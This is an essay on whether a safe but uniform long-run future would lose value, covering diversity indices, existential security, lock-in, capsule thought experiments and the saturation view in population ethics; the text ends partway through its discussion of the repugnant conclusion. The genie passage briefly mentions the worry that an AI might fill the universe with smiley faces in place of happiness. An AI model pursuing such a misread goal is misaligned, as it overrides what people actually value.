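# Would a safe, uniform world lose something of value? Safety and diversity in the long-run future

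## What a safe, uniform world means and why people disagree about it

A safe, uniform world is a lasting future with almost no danger or hardship, in which lives, cultures and values are much alike. Philosophers who study the long-run future take the prospect seriously because advanced technology might one day cure most disease, end war and scarcity, and give whoever governs the means to keep society as it is. Some people find this prospect repellent. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), John, "the Savage", turns down a painless civilisation and asks for danger instead. Others would gladly accept uniformity in exchange for an end to nearly everything that has ruined human lives.

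Some of this disagreement is about values. A good deal of it, though, comes from treating three separate changes as one.

### Three changes that debates run together

A safe, uniform world involves three changes. The first is an end to catastrophes that threaten everybody, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague. The second is an end to danger and hardship within individual lives, such as illness, poverty and accidents. The third is that lives, cultures and values become alike.

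A society can have little personal hardship and still be at risk of catastrophe, or the reverse. Suppose nobody in a society is poor or ill, but each century it runs a 1% risk of a plague that kills everyone. A person who lives eighty years there has less than a 1% chance of dying from the plague, so an ordinary life is very safe, but the civilisation will last only about 10,000 years on average. Conversely, a society that has dismantled its weapons and can stop any asteroid or plague might still be full of bankruptcies, frostbite and grief.

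Sameness is separate from safety. The philosopher Neil Levy imagined an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority one. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) discusses the case in its survey of the subject. Using the machine on every culture but one would make the world uniform without injuring anyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), written for Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-run future, describes a safe world that isn't uniform. In this "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live free of war and unnecessary suffering and choose among a diverse range of cultures.

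| | Varied | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Common-sense utopia: no war, little suffering, many cultures to choose from | Levy's machine has run on every culture but one, in a world already free of war and disease |
| Dangerous | The present: thousands of languages, and also nuclear weapons, epidemics and poverty | A conqueror has wiped out every people but one, and the survivors go hungry under a single creed |

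The dangerous, uniform cell has some historical precedent. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, describes the perpetrators of genocide as people who want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human and installing another. The table does not show how likely each combination is, only that a safe world is not uniform by definition. Whether safety and uniformity go together in practice is a question about causes, and answering it requires evidence.

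Ending hardship does make lives alike in one sense, because once a disease is gone, nobody has it. Mathieu Bouville and Sahotra Sarkar have both used such cases to argue against the idea that diversity is good in itself. If nearly everyone is healthy and rich, adding some sick or poor people would increase diversity, but it seems absurd to call that an improvement. Baum and Owe answer that these are differences of amount, while people who value diversity usually mean differences of type. They concede that the line blurs (carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide are different types of molecule because they contain different amounts of oxygen), but it is clear enough for this purpose. The world could get rid of malaria without losing any language, faith or style of music.

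### Good in itself, or good for something else

Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, whatever it leads to. It has instrumental value if it is good because it helps bring about something else. Variety in a set of tools, for example, has instrumental value because different jobs need different tools. If there were only one job, one tool would be enough.

Most of the usual reasons for wanting diversity are of this instrumental kind. Stirling (2007) collects many of them in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*. He says that diverse research programmes and energy supplies hedge against ignorance and surprise, encourage innovation and keep a society from getting stuck with one option. But diversifying on purpose means giving some room to options that look worse individually, and it can mean giving up common standards and economies of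 scale.

A completely safe world would remove many of those reasons, since there is no point in hedging against surprises that cannot come. If variety would still be worth having in such a world, then either it is good in itself or it serves a purpose that safety doesn't, such as helping people find out which ways of living are best. The safe, uniform world is therefore a test case for whether variety has value beyond its ordinary benefits.

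Diversity is a property of groups, not individuals. As Baum and Owe put it, one cannot sensibly ask how diverse a frog is (unless one means the microbes in its gut), only how diverse a frog and a human are together. A world could therefore lose diversity without anyone being worse off. Levy supposes that the people who go through the assimilation machine may even benefit, yet many of us still feel that the disappearance of their culture is bad. Anyone who holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone has to explain that feeling away.

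Attachment to existing cultures may also involve a third kind of value. The standard example is Napoleon's hat, which people value for its own sake rather than for its use, but only because of its connection with Napoleon. An identical hat without that connection would not have the same value. Philosophers say that Napoleon's hat has final value, meaning value as an end, without having intrinsic value. A language with a thousand years of poetry could well have value of this kind. If so, replacing it with a newly invented language would restore variety but would not replace what was lost.

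### Ten languages and a hundred speakers

"Variety" has had a loose meaning so far. Stirling finds that the many sciences that measure diversity all draw on three properties. Variety, in his narrower sense, is how many types there are, balance is how evenly the members of the group are spread across those types, and disparity is how much the types differ from one another. He points out that an ecosystem with twenty species of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from the insects, reptiles and mammals.

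He combines the three in a formula:

$$D=\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of the group that belong to types $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the difference between those types. The sum runs over every pair of types. $D$ is half the average difference between two members drawn at random. Suppose a hundred people speak one language each, and let the difference between languages run from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

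| How the hundred people speak | Number of languages | D |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated languages, ten speakers each | 10 | 0.45 |
| Two unrelated languages, fifty speakers each | 2 | 0.25 |
| Ten close relatives (difference 0.2), ten speakers each | 10 | 0.09 |
| Ten unrelated languages, one with 91 speakers and nine with a single speaker | 10 | about 0.086 |
| One language | 1 | 0 |

Two unrelated languages score higher than ten near-dialects, which repeats the point about the beetles. The two rows near the bottom of the scale are more troubling because their scores almost match, even though one has ten healthy dialects and the other has nine languages that are each one death away from vanishing. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely right way, and he offers the formula as a tool for trying different weightings.

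Counting cultures is not enough to measure diversity in the long-run future. A civilisation could have thousands of cultures and still have lost most of its diversity, either because nearly everyone belongs to one of them or because they now differ in little more than food and dress.

### Catastrophe, security and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or the permanent loss of most of what its future could have been worth. This debate is mostly about the second half of that definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why it isn't enough to define the term as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. And some outcomes would be similarly bad with people still alive, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small remnant at subsistence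 forever, or an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world. One natural approach is therefore to count any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Greaves mostly has lost welfare in mind, but allows that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could in principle qualify. The disappearance of variety might then count, if variety were valuable enough.

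Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines four classes of existential catastrophe in relation to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Permanent stagnation means that it survives but never reaches maturity. Flawed realisation means that it reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and cannot be fixed. Subsequent ruination means that it reaches maturity with good prospects but later destroys them.

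Only extinction requires that everybody die, and two of the other classes could include a perfectly safe world. A peaceful society that gave up science for good, and lived pleasantly at its present level until the sun grew too hot, would be a case of permanent stagnation. A mature civilisation that filled its share of the galaxy with one sort of mildly contented life might be a case of flawed realisation, but the classification does not settle what counts as a flaw. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters, and that these lives are as happy as lives can be, will find nothing wrong. Bostrom's definition also requires a drastic loss. A uniform future that was 5% worse than a varied one would fall far short of that, though the loss would still be great, given how long such a future could last.

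Existential security is Toby Ord's name for a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Aird (2020), in *What is existential security*, collects the passages from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) that explain it. The risk need not be zero, but the total over all future time must be low, so a comfortable society with a steady 1% risk per century is not secure. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century (0.9%, 0.81%, ...), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%, however many centuries passed. Aird adds that a constant risk would also qualify if it were tiny enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year, for example, adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

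People can still suffer injury and hardship in a world that has existential security. But a civilisation permanently stuck in a terrible state is not secure in Ord's sense, however long it lasts, because he counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or power so that they can hardly ever change again. MacAskill and Assadi describe it as a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Lock-in is hard to define because a society may stay the same without being trapped, if its rulers could change it but never want to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) therefore favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.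 Values lock in globally when the set that might prevail has become much smaller, and everyone with power holds values from that set and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die and cannot choose their successors' values. Forethought argues that very long lives, designed offspring and AI-run institutions could remove those limits.

Lock-in differs from uniformity. A permanent constitution might guarantee a thousand cultures their own territory, while the members of a uniform society might all change their views together every ten years. People who value safety can't object to every kind of lock-in, because existential security, as just defined, looks like a lock-in of one feature, humanity's survival, so the argument has to be about which features to fix.

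### Four positions and what divides them

Defenders of variety think a world with many kinds of life and culture is better than an equally happy world with few, even if nobody in it would notice the difference. Defenders of struggle think courage, achievement and meaning need real danger or hardship, so a life that could not go badly would be a lesser one. Defenders of an open future argue that nobody yet knows the best way to live, so society should keep experimenting. Others put existential security first, because a catastrophe could end every other good.

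These people object to different things. Common-sense utopia should please people who value variety, but it may well disappoint people who value struggle. The latter could live happily in a uniform society if, for example, everyone in it climbed mountains. Those who want an open future don't object to safety, or even to sameness, as long as people can still change course.

Much of the dispute is about whether variety is valuable in itself or only for what it brings, and whether a good life needs danger. If it does, it also matters whether danger that people choose, such as rock climbing, is enough, or whether it has to be imposed by others or by circumstances. There is also a factual dispute about how safety and uniformity are connected. Safety might *require* uniformity, if the only way to stop a few people from destroying everything were to control what everyone believes and does. Or safety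 might *cause* uniformity without requiring it, if people who are rich, secure and in constant touch gradually become more alike. A society could resist that process and stay safe, but if safety requires uniformity, it would have to choose between safety and variety.

Where there is a choice, people have to weigh the loss against the risk. MacAskill and Assadi give a numerical example in which terrorists could soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons, and a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the undiminished future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so the world should accept the risk. If the risk were 6%, the government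 would be the better choice. This result depends on the 5% figure, which combines the losses of diversity and freedom. A reader who objects to the coercion but not the uniformity could attribute nearly all of the 5% to coercion, and if a gentler government could reduce the loss to below 1%, it would be the better choice by the same calculation.

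## The case that variety is good in itself

The idea that a varied world is better than a uniform one is much older than worries about technology. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas rejected the argument that, since an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. In the translation in First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference*, he answers that "two natures are better than one only", and that a universe becomes more perfect by containing more kinds of thing, not more individuals of one kind.

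Aquinas's reasons were theological. He thought that a universe with many grades of goodness represents God more fully, and that creatures can do good to one another only if they are distinct and unequal. The second reason makes variety useful rather than good in itself. The first is awkward because it implies that the lower grades should exist along with the higher ones, so Aquinas would have to call it a loss if someone turned every stone into an angel.

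Four centuries later, Leibniz added in *Monadology* that variety must be combined with order. He compared the universe to a city that looks different from every direction. Each simple substance has its own perspective on the same whole, which yields "as much variety as possible, but with the greatest order possible", and this is what he meant by perfection. Neither a heap of unrelated things nor mere repetition would qualify. He thought repetition was a kind of poverty, like a library of a thousand handsome copies of Virgil.

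Leibniz also used the idea to explain why a good God would create a world with evil in it. As Heyd (2010) summarizes the argument in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, only a world without distinctions could have been free of evil, and such a world would not have been the best one. So people were arguing that variety is worth some suffering long before anyone could imagine engineering the suffering away. Most modern defenders of variety don't appeal to God, so they need another reason to agree with Aquinas about the angels.

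### Three things in a capsule

Baum and Owe look for that reason in thought experiments. Their first adapts a test by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who proposed that to find out whether something is good in itself, we should imagine it existing alone. The universe is about to crumble into dust and vanish. Humanity can send out one capsule, which will survive forever with three objects inside, and nobody will ever see it. Should it hold three cups, or a cup, a ball and a shoe? Baum and Owe would send one of each. A second cup, they feel, adds less than the first did, and a third adds less again. (Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, defends a similar principle for people, on which population growth has more value when there are few people than when there are many.)

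The cup, the ball and the shoe would be the last relics of humanity, so we might value them for their history, as we value Napoleon's hat. Baum and Owe therefore replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit. These things have never existed before and can exist only inside the capsule, and all that anyone knows about them is that they differ. Baum and Owe would still choose one of each. They then let a random process fill the capsule, in case the act of choosing was adding value. They still hope that the three objects will differ, and they conclude that the value of this variety, at least, must be intrinsic.

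When we don't know what the objects are, though, we have another reason to mix them. Suppose each type is equally likely to be wonderful or worthless. Three blarghs then have a one in two chance of all being worthless, while a blargh, a criftula and a dombit have a one in eight chance. The two cargoes are equally good on average, but a cautious person who didn't care about variety would still send the mixed one, much as an investor would.

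A later version of the case avoids this problem. Its passengers are three people who will live equally good lives whoever their companions are. Baum and Owe would still prefer the three to be different from one another. How well each life goes is fixed, so there is nothing to hedge against. This version is also much closer to the choice between a uniform civilisation and a varied one.

Some philosophers will see no value in variety itself even in these cases. Heyd thinks that natural diversity would have no more value in a world without humans than the treasures of the Louvre would, so he would see none in the diversity of the blarghs. For the capsule with people in it, he reports Brian Barry's question: *for whom* is the more diverse world richer? By stipulation, it is richer for nobody, so on Barry's view the mixed crew is no improvement. Baum and Owe expect their intuitions to be fairly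 ordinary, but they offer no survey evidence.

### How much variety, and how much it weighs

Three objects are too few to show whether variety stays good as it increases. To test this, Baum and Owe imagine a box that maximises the diversity of whatever people put into it without changing anything else, including how useful that diversity is. People could put in the Amazon rainforest or the whole Milky Way. If variety is good, more of it should be better, so everything should go in the box. But a happy medium also has some appeal, as with a painting that is neither bare nor cluttered. The philosopher Katie McShane, whom they cite, describes a natural world with so many kinds of things, so unlike each other, that it has hardly any unity or cohesion.

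Baum and Owe tentatively favor more variety. They think McShane's world sounds bad because its ecosystems would stop working, which the box rules out by definition. They suspect that any remaining preference for a happy medium reflects a taste in art, or minds too limited to take in so much complexity. Leibniz could not have accepted this answer, because he thought order was part of what makes the world good, not just a means of keeping it running. In his view, a chaotic world would be missing something even if everything in it functioned. But this dispute gives little support to uniformity, since a happy medium between chaos and sameness is still some way from sameness.

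It is also unclear what the box would do. If everybody keeps one common language, so that society still works, and the box gives each person a second, it could invent an unrelated language for everyone, create one huge family of related languages, or give some languages many speakers and others few. Each outcome is the most diverse on some definition. Heyd concludes from problems like this that there is no neutral way to measure diversity. If one supermarket stocks more kinds of soup and another stocks more brands of fewer kinds, we can't say which has more variety until we decide what the variety is for. Biologists still have no single agreed measure of biodiversity either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics*. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximise variety. It is less serious for someone who only wants to avoid uniformity,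 because a shop whose only soup is one brand of tomato has less variety than either supermarket on any sensible measure.

Baum and Owe do offer a rough definition. If they were choosing a hundred objects, they would take somewhere between 80 and 90 types, with several members of some types and only one of others, because a hundred single specimens make a monotonous pattern. (With only three objects, they would still take one of each type.) They admit that the range is not exact, but it conflicts with Stirling's formula, which gives a slightly higher score to the hundred single specimens. If every type is completely different from every other, they score 0.495, while 85 types, made up of 75 single specimens, five pairs and five trios, score 0.493.

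Their last thought experiment is about how much variety is worth when it means giving up something else of value. A genie offers to rearrange all the matter in the cosmos, within the laws of physics, into whatever state is morally best. The idea comes from debates about advanced AI, where one worry was that a machine might mistake smiley faces for happiness and fill the universe with them. Baum and Owe assume that the genie makes no such mistakes. If one small pattern of atoms produced more wellbeing than any other pattern of its size, the way to get the most wellbeing would be to repeat it everywhere, which would make the universe about as uniform as we can imagine.

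The two authors disagree about what to ask the genie for. One would use variety only as a tiebreaker, asking for as much wellbeing as possible and then as much variety as the genie can add without reducing wellbeing. The other would give up a little wellbeing for variety. Both think variety should not count for much when other values are at stake.

How much the two views differ in practice depends on how often ties occur. If one tile is even slightly better than all the others, the first view implies a cosmos of identical tiles, while the second might allow a very slightly less happy mixture. But it is doubtful that anyone can rank a life devoted to music against a life devoted to mathematics that finely. If many quite different lives are equally good, the tiebreaker alone would fill the cosmos with variety. Even a very weak preference for variety is therefore enough to reject a uniformity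 that brings no benefit, though it would not justify accepting much danger.

### Extinctions, bank robbers and kinds of pain

Several objections start from cases where valuing variety seems to lead to the wrong judgment, or to one that is too weak. Elliott Sober noticed that many environmentalists are alarmed by any extinction. But in a world with a great many species, losing one hardly changes the total diversity, so diversity can't be what alarms them. Levy used his assimilation machine to make the same argument about cultures. If it turned every Inuit into a Western, English-speaking liberal, the world would still have plenty of cultures, but the loss of Inuit culture would bother us far more than the small drop in diversity could explain.

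Baum and Owe answer that both arguments show only that people care about something besides diversity, perhaps the species or the culture itself. That seems right. Sober's reasoning can also support valuing diversity, because each loss matters more as fewer kinds remain. If a population divides evenly among unrelated languages, going from a hundred languages to ninety-nine lowers its score on Stirling's formula by about 0.00005. Going from ten to nine lowers it by about 0.006, and going from two to one lowers it by 0.25, to zero. Diversity may therefore be a weak reason to save one more beetle species today but a strong reason not to lose the last alternative to a single way of life.

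Patrick Shin argues that racial diversity is not intrinsically valuable because its value depends on the setting. It matters in a school because of its effects there, but he thinks it would be absurd to care whether a gang of bank robbers, their hostages, or a group of donors to disaster relief were racially diverse. Baum and Owe disagree. If bank robbers were the only people who could survive the end of the universe, and their lives would be equally good either way, Baum and Owe would prefer a racially diverse group of robbers.

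In the capsule, however, the robbers are the only people who exist. In an ordinary city the same people exist whether or not they rob banks, so a more diverse gang does not make the world more diverse. Someone who values variety could therefore agree with Shin about the gang and hold that only the variety of the world as a whole counts. This claim is narrower than Baum and Owe's, but it is enough for comparing whole worlds. It also resolves a case of Bouville's. Since few prisoners are women, a government could make its prisons more diverse by locking up more women. Baum and Owe say that other values outweigh diversity here. On the narrower claim, diversity gives no reason to lock up more women, because moving a woman into a cell adds no variety to the world.

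Bouville and Sarkar's examples of sickness and poverty are harder to dismiss in this way, because making someone ill or poor changes what the world contains. Besides distinguishing amounts from types, Baum and Owe try removing the usefulness of wealth from the example. They compare two rich families with one rich family and one poor one, and suppose that all four are equally happy. They find it plausible that the mixed pair is better, because its members find happiness in more than one way. But they concede that this makes the difference in wealth a means to something else. They also point out that evenness increases diversity on Stirling's definition, so a gap between rich and poor would reduce it. This reply is hard to reconcile with their own choice among the hundred objects, where they wanted some unevenness for its own sake. The distinction between types and amounts is a better defence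 than either of these replies.

Baum and Owe struggle most with a case of their own, in which three people must travel in the capsule and all three will be in excruciating pain. Is it better if the three suffer in different ways or in the same way? Baum and Owe tentatively prefer a single kind of pain.

If they are right, whether variety is good depends on what varies. The obvious explanation is that variety among good things makes a world better and variety among bad things makes it worse. One could also drop variety as a separate ingredient and say that the first example of any kind counts for more than later ones, for better or worse. Formal theories of repeated lives take roughly this approach. On either view, Aquinas's lower grades of being can still have a place in the world, provided that they are good.

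### Usefulness, beauty and attachment

People may dislike the idea of a uniform world even if variety has no intrinsic value. Variety is so often useful that they might want it out of habit, even where it has no use. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, argues that usefulness cannot fully explain why many people value the variety of species. Many species are redundant, meaning that others could do the same job in the ecosystem, and an ecosystem that loses an important species may turn from prairie into forest rather than collapse.

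Morrow concludes that biodiversity has intrinsic value in the deliberately weak sense that it has some value apart from its uses. This claim does not give biodiversity the moral standing that a person or an animal might have, or require value to exist independently of anyone who values things. Morrow mostly shifts the burden of proof to those who deny the claim, on the grounds that many people sincerely value biodiversity for itself, that doing so seems admirable rather than harmful, and that treating a valuable thing as worthless is a worse moral error than treating a worthless thing as valuable.

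That is a decent reason for people alive today to protect variety, but it is less useful for judging a future in which nobody cares about it. Donald Maier argues that people's values depend on the conditions they grow up in, so generations raised among fewer species will value the world they find. Morrow replies that this argument can support any policy, because people raised among many species would come to value that world too. The reply also applies to cultures. If people would be content in either a uniform world or a varied one, we can't use their contentment to decide which to create. But anyone who believes that things have value only when actual people value them has no other basis for deciding, and must accept that a uniform world would lack nothing of value once nobody alive missed variety.

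Beauty is another possible reason to value variety. Attfield (2011) explains in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance* that Sober himself based his case for environmentalism on the aesthetic value of nature. The legal scholar Sienho Yee defends social diversity by calling it beautiful and glorious, and adds that "we just like it". George Sher objects that this is merely taste. Baum and Owe answer that all claims about intrinsic value rest on intuitions, so the objection would also rule out much of moral philosophy. Their reply is fair, but it does not show that the intuition in favor of diversity is about anything more than beauty.

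Imagining a civilisation of nearly identical people who live among varied landscapes, buildings and music might help to separate the wish for beauty from the wish for varied lives. If something still seems to be missing, we must care about variety in the lives themselves. Otherwise, we wanted beauty. Heyd identifies another motive to separate out, the archivist's wish to keep a record of whatever has existed. A museum or a gene bank can satisfy that wish. A uniform world could maintain a perfect museum of every culture it had replaced, so anyone who would still regret losing those cultures wants more than a record.

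Another argument appeals to our attachment to what already exists. Heyd mentions an estimate that 99.9% of all the species that have ever lived are extinct, and asks why we should worry about the panda if we don't regret losing the dinosaurs. One answer is that the panda still exists. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He describes two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond how much value it has: as the particular thing it is, and for its special relation to us. He adds briefly that we should accept some things as given.

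*Finding Oneself in the Other*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Cohen's bias as non-absolute. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes a passage in which Cohen declines to say how much weight the bias should have against other considerations. Philosophers also disagree about its basis. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) distinguishes three explanations and favours an "object-affecting" one, which starts from how our choices affect the valuable objects themselves. A critic could say that the bias merely generalises from love, where partiality is natural, to things that nobody in particular loves. Personal attachments also fade. Heyd notes that Yiddish newspapers mattered to Jews who had emigrated from eastern Europe to America, but their children grew up reading English and had no interest in the papers.

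Attachment probably explains much of the unease about Levy's machine, because many people would still mind if the machine turned the Inuit into members of a newly invented, equally distinctive culture. But attachment cannot explain a preference for three different strangers in a capsule, since nobody has a history with them.

The two attitudes can conflict. In a world that had been uniform for thousands of years, the one surviving culture would be old, valuable and much loved. A defender of variety would want new ways of life to develop alongside it, even at some risk to the old one, while Cohen's bias would be a reason to keep the old culture as it was.

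## How the value of a life might fall as similar lives multiply

Baum and Owe thought that a second cup in the capsule would add less value than the first, and a third less again, but they didn't work out how much less. A population axiology, a theory that ranks worlds containing different numbers and kinds of lives, has to specify how much value each additional similar life adds. On most of these theories, it makes no difference whether the lives in a world resemble one another.

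### One excellent life, copied

The simplest population axiology is the total view, on which a world's value is the sum of its inhabitants' welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. Suppose two kinds of life take the same resources to create, and one contains 100 units of welfare while the other contains 99. Anyone with fixed resources then gets the highest total by creating as many lives of the first kind as possible and none of the second.

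In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, William MacAskill argues that digital minds would let people search for the design that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and then copy it exactly, which nobody could do with human beings. On the total view, the best future might be galaxies filled with copies of one blissful life, like the tiled cosmos that Baum and Owe's genie could have made.

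MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, hardly any two lives are alike, and the best are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, and he calls the underlying principle the Value of Variety. It says that if two worlds are equally large and everyone in both has an excellent life, then a world of widely different lives is better, other things equal, than a world of identical ones.

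Homogeneity has higher total and average welfare than Variety, and everyone in it is equally well off, so egalitarians have no objection to it either. MacAskill shows that two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is better. Under Pareto, a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose three different people have lives worth 98, 99 and 100. Raising the first two to 100 is an improvement by Pareto. The result has the same welfare levels as three copies of the best life, so the two are equally good by Anonymity, and the three copies must be better than the original trio. Anyone who prefers Variety therefore has to reject at least one of the principles as stated. MacAskill restricts both to comparisons in which the types of life stay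 the same.

### Does a rerun add anything?

In *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a universe that collapses and starts again, with everything happening exactly as before, down to the last thought. If one run is worth $x$, there are four simple options for what further runs are worth.

| Option | Value of two runs | Value of endless runs |
|---|---|---|
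| Equal value | $x$ | $x$ |
| Linear value | $2x$ | Infinite |
| Diminishing returns | More than $x$, less than $2x$ | Finite or infinite |
| Loss of value | Less than $x$ | Lower still, perhaps infinitely bad |

Schwitzgebel rejects the first and last options by imagining a goldfish with a thirty-second memory that swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes. Each lap is identical, and the fish enjoys every one as if it were new. Stopping it after the first lap, or the millionth, would deprive it of something good, so repetition must add value. He then grants that the first time may be special, which would make diminishing returns the right option. But the goldfish example doesn't support that last step, because someone who holds the total view can agree about the fish and still insist that the second lap is worth exactly as much as the first.

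MacAskill's main argument for diminishing returns is based on what we would want for ourselves. He thinks that most people, given an extremely long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating the single best moment forever, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. Some philosophers in the utilitarian tradition judge an outcome by imagining that they will live through every life in it, one after another. If you would want variety in that enormous life, you should also want it across the lives of different people.

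Nobody has ever experienced endless repetition without boredom. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's draft, argues that we can't really imagine it, so our ordinary dislike of monotony still affects our judgment. We then count boredom twice, once in the welfare figures and once as a separate loss.

Even if the analogy with a single life holds, it favours variety in some things and sameness in others. In a comment on the online essay *Population ethics and the value of variety*, Cleo Nardo discusses the principle "Live Every Life Once", on which a planner should choose as if one person faced everybody's life in sequence. Most of us want to read different books over a lifetime, so on this principle it is better if Alice and Bob read different books. But if someone wants to keep the same religion for life, it is better if Alice and Bob share a religion. According to the essay itself, eating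 the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, may well be twice as good as eating it once, but a musician who wrote a song, forgot it and wrote it again would be horrified to find out.

MacAskill also argues that being first can add value. The original of Michelangelo's *David* seems worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. A commenter on the draft replies that if a polar bear takes an otherwise ordinary walk along a route no polar bear has taken before, being first adds nothing. The *David* and the first journey to the South Pole may impress us because they took genius and courage, which the bear's walk did not.

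### From counting heads to mapping lives

Earlier theories made each extra life count for less regardless of what the lives were like. On Hurka's principle, the value a new person adds depends only on how many people there already are, so the ten-billionth person adds the same small amount whether she is a copy of her neighbours or unlike anyone who has ever lived. Such theories are called variable-value theories. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes them as close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones. In *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, Hudson replies that Hurka's compromise is no better than either of the views it combines.

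Other philosophers considered the differences between lives. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, explores the value of diversity as one way to solve the repugnant conclusion, a well-known problem for the total view. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, imagines a society that sends out ships carrying frozen embryos to found colonies of a million people each. It can build many ships if they all carry identical twins of the same million embryos, or fewer if every colony is genetically unique. He stipulates that the identical colonies would have more total welfare, even after allowing for the risk of genetic uniformity, and that the colonists wouldn't mind having near-copies elsewhere. He still thinks the greater variety of experience counts in favour of the unique colonies, but he leaves open how much.

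The saturation view puts this idea into a formula. Its basic units can be whole lives or single experiences, and each unit has a welfare level and a type. The type covers what the life or experience is like (joyful, visual, complex and so on) but not how good it is. All the possible types form a kind of map, on which similar types lie close together. The first step is to work out how much good there is at and around each point $s$ on the map:

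$$I^+(s)=\sum_{i:\,u_i>0} f(u_i)\,\kappa\!\left(\frac{d(t_i,s)}{R(u_i)}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the type of unit $i$, $u_i$ is its welfare, $R(u_i)$ is its reach, and $d(t_i,s)$ is the distance between its type and the point $s$. In the simplest version, $f(u_i) = u_i$. The function $\kappa$ equals 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at the edge of the reach. A copy therefore adds its full welfare at the same point as the original, a similar life adds part of its welfare there, and a very different life adds nothing there. The same sum over bad lives, using the absolute value of their welfare, gives $I^-(s)$.

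The second step converts these quantities into value and adds up the map:

$$V=\int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^+(s)\big)\,d\mu(s)-\int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^-(s)\big)\,d\mu(s)$$

Returns diminish because the function $\varphi$, which starts at 0, rises more and more slowly towards its upper limit of 1. $C(s)$ is the most value that the point $s$ can contribute, and $\mu$ measures the size of each region of the map. The sum of $C$ over the whole map is finite, so there are limits to how good and how bad any world can be. MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel under an array of lamps. Each life sends current to the lamps above its own hue and the neighbouring ones, but a lamp that is already bright gets only slightly brighter. He also assumes that no single type can light the whole wheel, however many copies exist.

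The effect appears in a simplified model where all lives are equally good, different types never overlap, and $n$ lives of one type are together worth $n/(n+10)$.

| World | Score on the total view | Score in the toy version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lives of one type | 100 | 0.91 |
| Ten types, ten lives of each | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 lives of one type | 1,000 | 0.99 |

On the total view, the first two worlds are equally good, while on the toy version the second is more than five times as good as the first. Creating 900 more copies in the first world would add only 0.08. A single life of a new type would add 0.09, 111 times as much as one more copy would.

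The 10 in the formula is arbitrary, and far smaller than anything MacAskill has in mind. In a follow-up replying to comments on the draft, MacAskill writes that a copy adds almost as much as the original, so two blissful clones are a lot better than one. If it took a trillion copies, instead of ten, to get halfway to the limit, uniformity would be a serious loss only in futures vastly larger than the present. If all eight billion people alive today were identical, the world would be less than 1% worse than if no two of them were alike. But a civilisation of $10^{20}$ identical people would have almost none of the value it would have if they all differed.

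### Muzak and potatoes

MacAskill values the theory partly because it offers a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* states the conclusion exactly: for any population, however large and well off, a big enough population of people whose lives are only barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this by simple multiplication. Ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a total of a trillion, and more than 100 trillion people with 0.01 units each have a higher total. Parfit pictured the larger world as one of Muzak and potatoes. In a "very repugnant" version, the larger world also contains any number of lives of extreme suffering, but is still better if it has enough lives that are barely worth living.

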